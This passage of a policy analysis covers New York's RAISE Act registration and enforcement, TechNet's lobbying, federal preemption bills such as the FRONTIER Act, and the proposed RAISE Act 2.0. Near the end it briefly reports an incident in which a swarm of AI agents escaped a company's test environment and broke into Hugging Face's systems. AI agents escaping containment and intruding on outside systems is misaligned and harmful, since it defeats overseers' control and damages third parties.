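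### Registration and enforcement in late 2026

WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September 2026 that registration requirements would begin in November. The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

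After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file, in addition to any fee it owes. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with more than $500 million. The attorney general can add a larger fine for failing to submit a required document.

New York's registration requirement may or may not be the kind of "AI registry" that TechNet opposes. TechNet does not define the term but uses it in a principle about forcing companies to publish proprietary information, so it may mean a public list of AI systems. New York registers companies, not models, and will publish only the list of companies that have filed and some of their details. The fee and the ownership questions still add to the compliance work that TechNet wants states to limit. Once published, the list will show which TechNet members have registered.

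On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), which will lead enforcement of the Act. Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will head the unit. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also help enforce laws on chatbots and on intimate images made with AI, and will develop policy proposals. TechNet has long preferred enforcement by state agencies to private lawsuits, so it has little reason in principle to object to the unit. But a specialised team makes the state more likely to use the fines that TechNet considers excessive.

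### Whether TechNet influenced the changes

Several changes match what TechNet wanted, but Hochul could have made all of them by copying California's SB 53, so the differences between the two laws are better evidence of whether TechNet influenced the Act. The amended Act includes none of the three things TechNet and its allies had asked California for: time to correct violations, an end to a developer's duties once another company modified its model, and coverage based on risk. Most of its departures from SB 53 go against TechNet's positions, including the shorter deadline, the higher fines for repeat violations, registration and rulemaking. The missing whistleblower section favours TechNet, but the sponsors had removed it before Hochul was involved.

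The test cannot fully rule out TechNet's influence, because the group may have privately supported a copy of SB 53 as the best outcome available. Axios reported that AI companies and startups were urging Hochul's side to bring the bill closer to SB 53, and some of those companies may have been TechNet members. But members also lobby for themselves, and neither Axios nor Lapowsky named TechNet in their accounts of the redline.

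Other groups were much more visible. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running an advertisement against Bores, who was then running for Congress, in the week of the redline. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the group had scared Hochul, but this was a guess. Her spokesperson denied that campaign donations affect government decisions. Bores had also recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, so money was coming from both sides of the dispute.

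Even the local industry's preferences do not explain the redline well. Tech:NYC took part in negotiations with lawmakers and indicated it preferred some of the June bill's language to SB 53's, according to Lapowsky's sources. Hochul's proposal did not reflect those preferences and went further than Tech:NYC had asked. She may have wanted New York's rules to match California's while President Trump was preparing an order against state AI laws.

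The only documented link between TechNet and New York's law is indirect, through California's SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 said the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, the maximum fine was cut, and some categories of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm. New York later copied the narrower incident definitions and adopted the $1 million maximum for first violations. The committee named TechNet as one of five organisations opposing SB 53 or seeking amendments, so TechNet may have helped to shape New York's law months before Hochul acted on the bill.

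That link is weak evidence of TechNet's own influence, because the committee did not attribute any change to a particular group. SB 53 also drew on recommendations from the expert working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. One of the listed concessions raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted more of the small developers that TechNet and its allies said the law should cover.

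## TechNet's case for a federal law that overrides state rules

No amendment in Albany could have given TechNet what it asks of Congress, which is a single national AI framework that overrides state law. TechNet's *2026 Federal Policy Principles* (2026) call for "federal preemption of state laws and regulations" and warn that state AI laws could become harder to follow than the current mix of state privacy laws. TechNet doesn't set out its reasoning step by step, but the case depends on four claims:

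1. AI services cross state lines.
2. The states' rules for them differ.
3. Those differences cost more than they protect.
4. Congress will set an adequate standard instead.

### How well the patchwork argument holds up

Few people dispute that AI services cross state lines. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines", because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. That is a good reason for Congress to legislate, and also a reason for New York to act in the meantime, since a model trained in California can harm New Yorkers.

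The claim that state rules differ was weak when Governor Hochul signed the amended Act, because she had copied most of it from California's SB 53. The claim has become stronger since Illinois enacted its own law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, a think-tank report from October 2026, counts three states with frontier AI laws. Of the three, only Illinois requires independent audits. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as New York does, and protects whistleblowers, as California does.

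The core duties are still much the same. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with European rules and voluntary industry commitments. All of them call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce their models' risks. A company can meet most requirements of the three state laws by following the strictest rule on each point, such as reporting every incident within 72 hours.

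TechNet does not estimate how much the differences between frontier laws cost. Its comparison with privacy law is loose, because privacy laws reach many businesses, while New York's full duties apply only to the largest frontier developers. Few of TechNet's members are in that group, and those that are can afford some duplicate paperwork. Letting states legislate also has a benefit. CSIS argues that states have served as test beds, where the heaviest proposals failed and more moderate ones became law, and that Congress should learn from the results.

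The weakest part of TechNet's argument is its reliance on Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in early November 2026 there was still no federal frontier AI law. The White House prefers voluntary arrangements. It announced an accord with AI companies in September, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. In October President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but an assessment would not set a national standard.

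TechNet could reply that it is asking Congress to fix this. One of its 2026 principles is that federal law should override "additional or inconsistent" state rules on harms it already addresses. Under that principle, New York's law would stay in place until Congress acted. But in October 2025 TechNet requested a moratorium on state frontier laws, which would remove the state rules first, with no guarantee of when anything would replace them.

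### The executive order and Trump's legislative framework

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the amended Act remains valid unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

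Hochul signed the June bill eight days after the order. Lawyers at Skadden expected the Department of Commerce to classify the RAISE Act as burdensome and thought a Justice Department lawsuit was likely (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). It is unconfirmed whether the Justice Department has sued or whether New York has lost any funding. The order has not visibly delayed the law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, published on 12 November 2026, still gave the law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

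In March 2026 the White House followed the order with recommendations for a national AI law. CSIS describes them as a short document aimed at a light-touch federal framework that would override existing and future state AI laws. A law enacted on those terms would displace the amended Act. The recommendations only outlined a law, so it is impossible to tell which of New York's duties would have had a federal replacement.

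TechNet welcomed the framework. Its president and chief executive, Linda Moore, thanked the administration for its leadership and said it was "past time that Congress advanced federal AI legislation", but did not mention New York. TechNet asked for a law that focuses on high-risk uses and national security, lets the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop the technical standards, and avoids "a patchwork of conflicting state laws".

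### The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act for comment on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, which they had not yet introduced as a bill. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced that spring, had persuaded her. The two sides agreed to override state laws and put federal duties in their place.

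The draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* concludes that the clause would probably affect the New York, California and Illinois frontier laws most. The clause would not block laws about what happens after a model's release, so New York might have argued that some of its incident reporting could continue.

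On 23 July the same two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It keeps more of New York's duties than the draft did and goes beyond them in several places. In the table, the draft's terms come from the Future of Privacy Forum and the bill's from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Amended Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Kept | Kept |
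| Incident reports within 72 hours, mostly for events that caused harm | 15 days; no harm needed | 72 hours; no harm needed |
| Registration every two years | Dropped | Every year |
| No outside audits | Every six months, by a licensed organisation | Every year; the largest developers also need continuing review by a licensed organisation |
| Fines of up to $1m, then $3m | Up to $1m per violation per day | Up to $1m per violation per day |
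| No power to halt a model | Not covered in the Forum's analysis | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

The incident reporting requirements differ greatly. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. The amended Act does not require this.

Smaller developers would also face a greater risk of fines. New York cannot fine a frontier developer with $200 million in annual revenue for failing to report an incident under the amended Act, but the same developer could owe up to $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act.

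Whether the FRONTIER Act would displace the amended Act depends partly on the word "new", which the bill does not define. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. If "new" means obligations created after the federal law passes, the amended Act would survive. But Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists New York's law among the clause's targets, and a ban on enforcement makes most sense if it covers existing laws. The clause therefore probably covers the amended Act, although a court would give the bill's wording more weight than a summary. The clause has no end date, whereas the draft has a three-year limit.

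Even on that reading, a few parts of New York's law might remain. The amended Act requires developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and that duty is not clearly a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. New York's attorney general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal law. In its privacy principles, TechNet similarly asks Congress to let state attorneys general enforce a federal standard.

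Timing is a bigger problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the June draft could remove state laws before the slower parts of the federal system were ready. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, but developers would have up to a year to publish a framework, and the government would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. In the meantime, New York could lose its rules with only part of the federal replacement in place.

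TechNet welcomed the FRONTIER Act but did not endorse it. In a statement, Moore described the bill as part of a continuing conversation and promised to keep working with its sponsors. She also called the June draft "a constructive starting point", which is TechNet's clearest known comment on that draft. TechNet said the country needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks, but it did not mention state laws or preemption.

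That silence is surprising, given how prominent preemption is in TechNet's principles. The FRONTIER Act's other terms may explain it. The bill would introduce yearly audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, but TechNet considers mandatory audits premature and opposes "shutdown" requirements. A company that follows TechNet's principles might reasonably prefer New York's amended Act to the federal bill, at least until more states pass stricter laws.

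Neither proposal has become law. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. There is no sign that the sponsors introduced the full draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill, H.R. 9925, still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and no later progress is confirmed. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

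A Democratic majority takes over in January, and another industry group, Chamber of Progress, has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The sponsors would have to introduce a new bill, perhaps with different terms on preemption.

### RAISE Act 2.0

New York's sponsors have moved further from TechNet's position. At the end of October 2026, Senator Gounardes and Assembly Member Jordan Wright introduced S10731, called the RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on developing their models over three years. They would have to report every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, and tell the state within 72 hours if a model's risk or the level of automation increased significantly. According to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers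 Crack Down on AI*, the bill would also require risk assessments every 90 days and allow fines of up to $1 million a day, or $3 million a day for later violations.

The bill would also bring back the outside audits that the sponsors dropped in 2025. State-licensed examiners would evaluate each company's safety practices and risk assessments. Gounardes had proposed a narrower bill on third-party verification in May (New York State Senate, 2026).

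Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fox-Sowell that regulators currently learn most of what they know from the companies or from employees who speak up. He cited a July incident in which a swarm of AI agents escaped a company's internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform. Outside researchers had only a few days to investigate it and limited access to company information.

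TechNet objects that audits have no settled technical standards. Licensing would partly answer this, since the state could refuse unqualified examiners, but it would not give examiners a reliable test for whether a model is dangerous. TechNet also wants audits to concentrate on AI systems already on the market, whereas this bill is largely about research inside the companies. Finally, it wants an audit accepted in one jurisdiction to count in others. Otherwise, a large developer could need a New York examiner, an auditor for Illinois and, if the FRONTIER Act passed, a federally licensed reviewer as well. The patchwork argument is much more convincing against this bill than against the amended Act.

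TechNet's case is most convincing on computing power. The bill would let the state's new AI office limit the computing that a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. A company cannot comply with such a limit by meeting the strictest state's paperwork requirements. If New York restricted the training of a model, customers in every other state might have to wait for it too. Supporters could answer that a catastrophe would also affect people outside New York, and that no federal official has a clear legal power to impose such a limit.

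The FRONTIER Act might not protect companies from the bill's limit on computing. It would very probably block the new audits and reports, because it reserves those areas for federal law. But New York could argue that the Act does not override a limit on computing, because such a limit is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Developers would reply that the limit conflicts with the federal system for suspending dangerous models. The June draft was broader, because it would have overridden any state law that specifically regulates model development.

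TechNet is not known to have responded publicly to the RAISE Act 2.0. The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee in early November. New York's two-year legislative term ends in December, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January.
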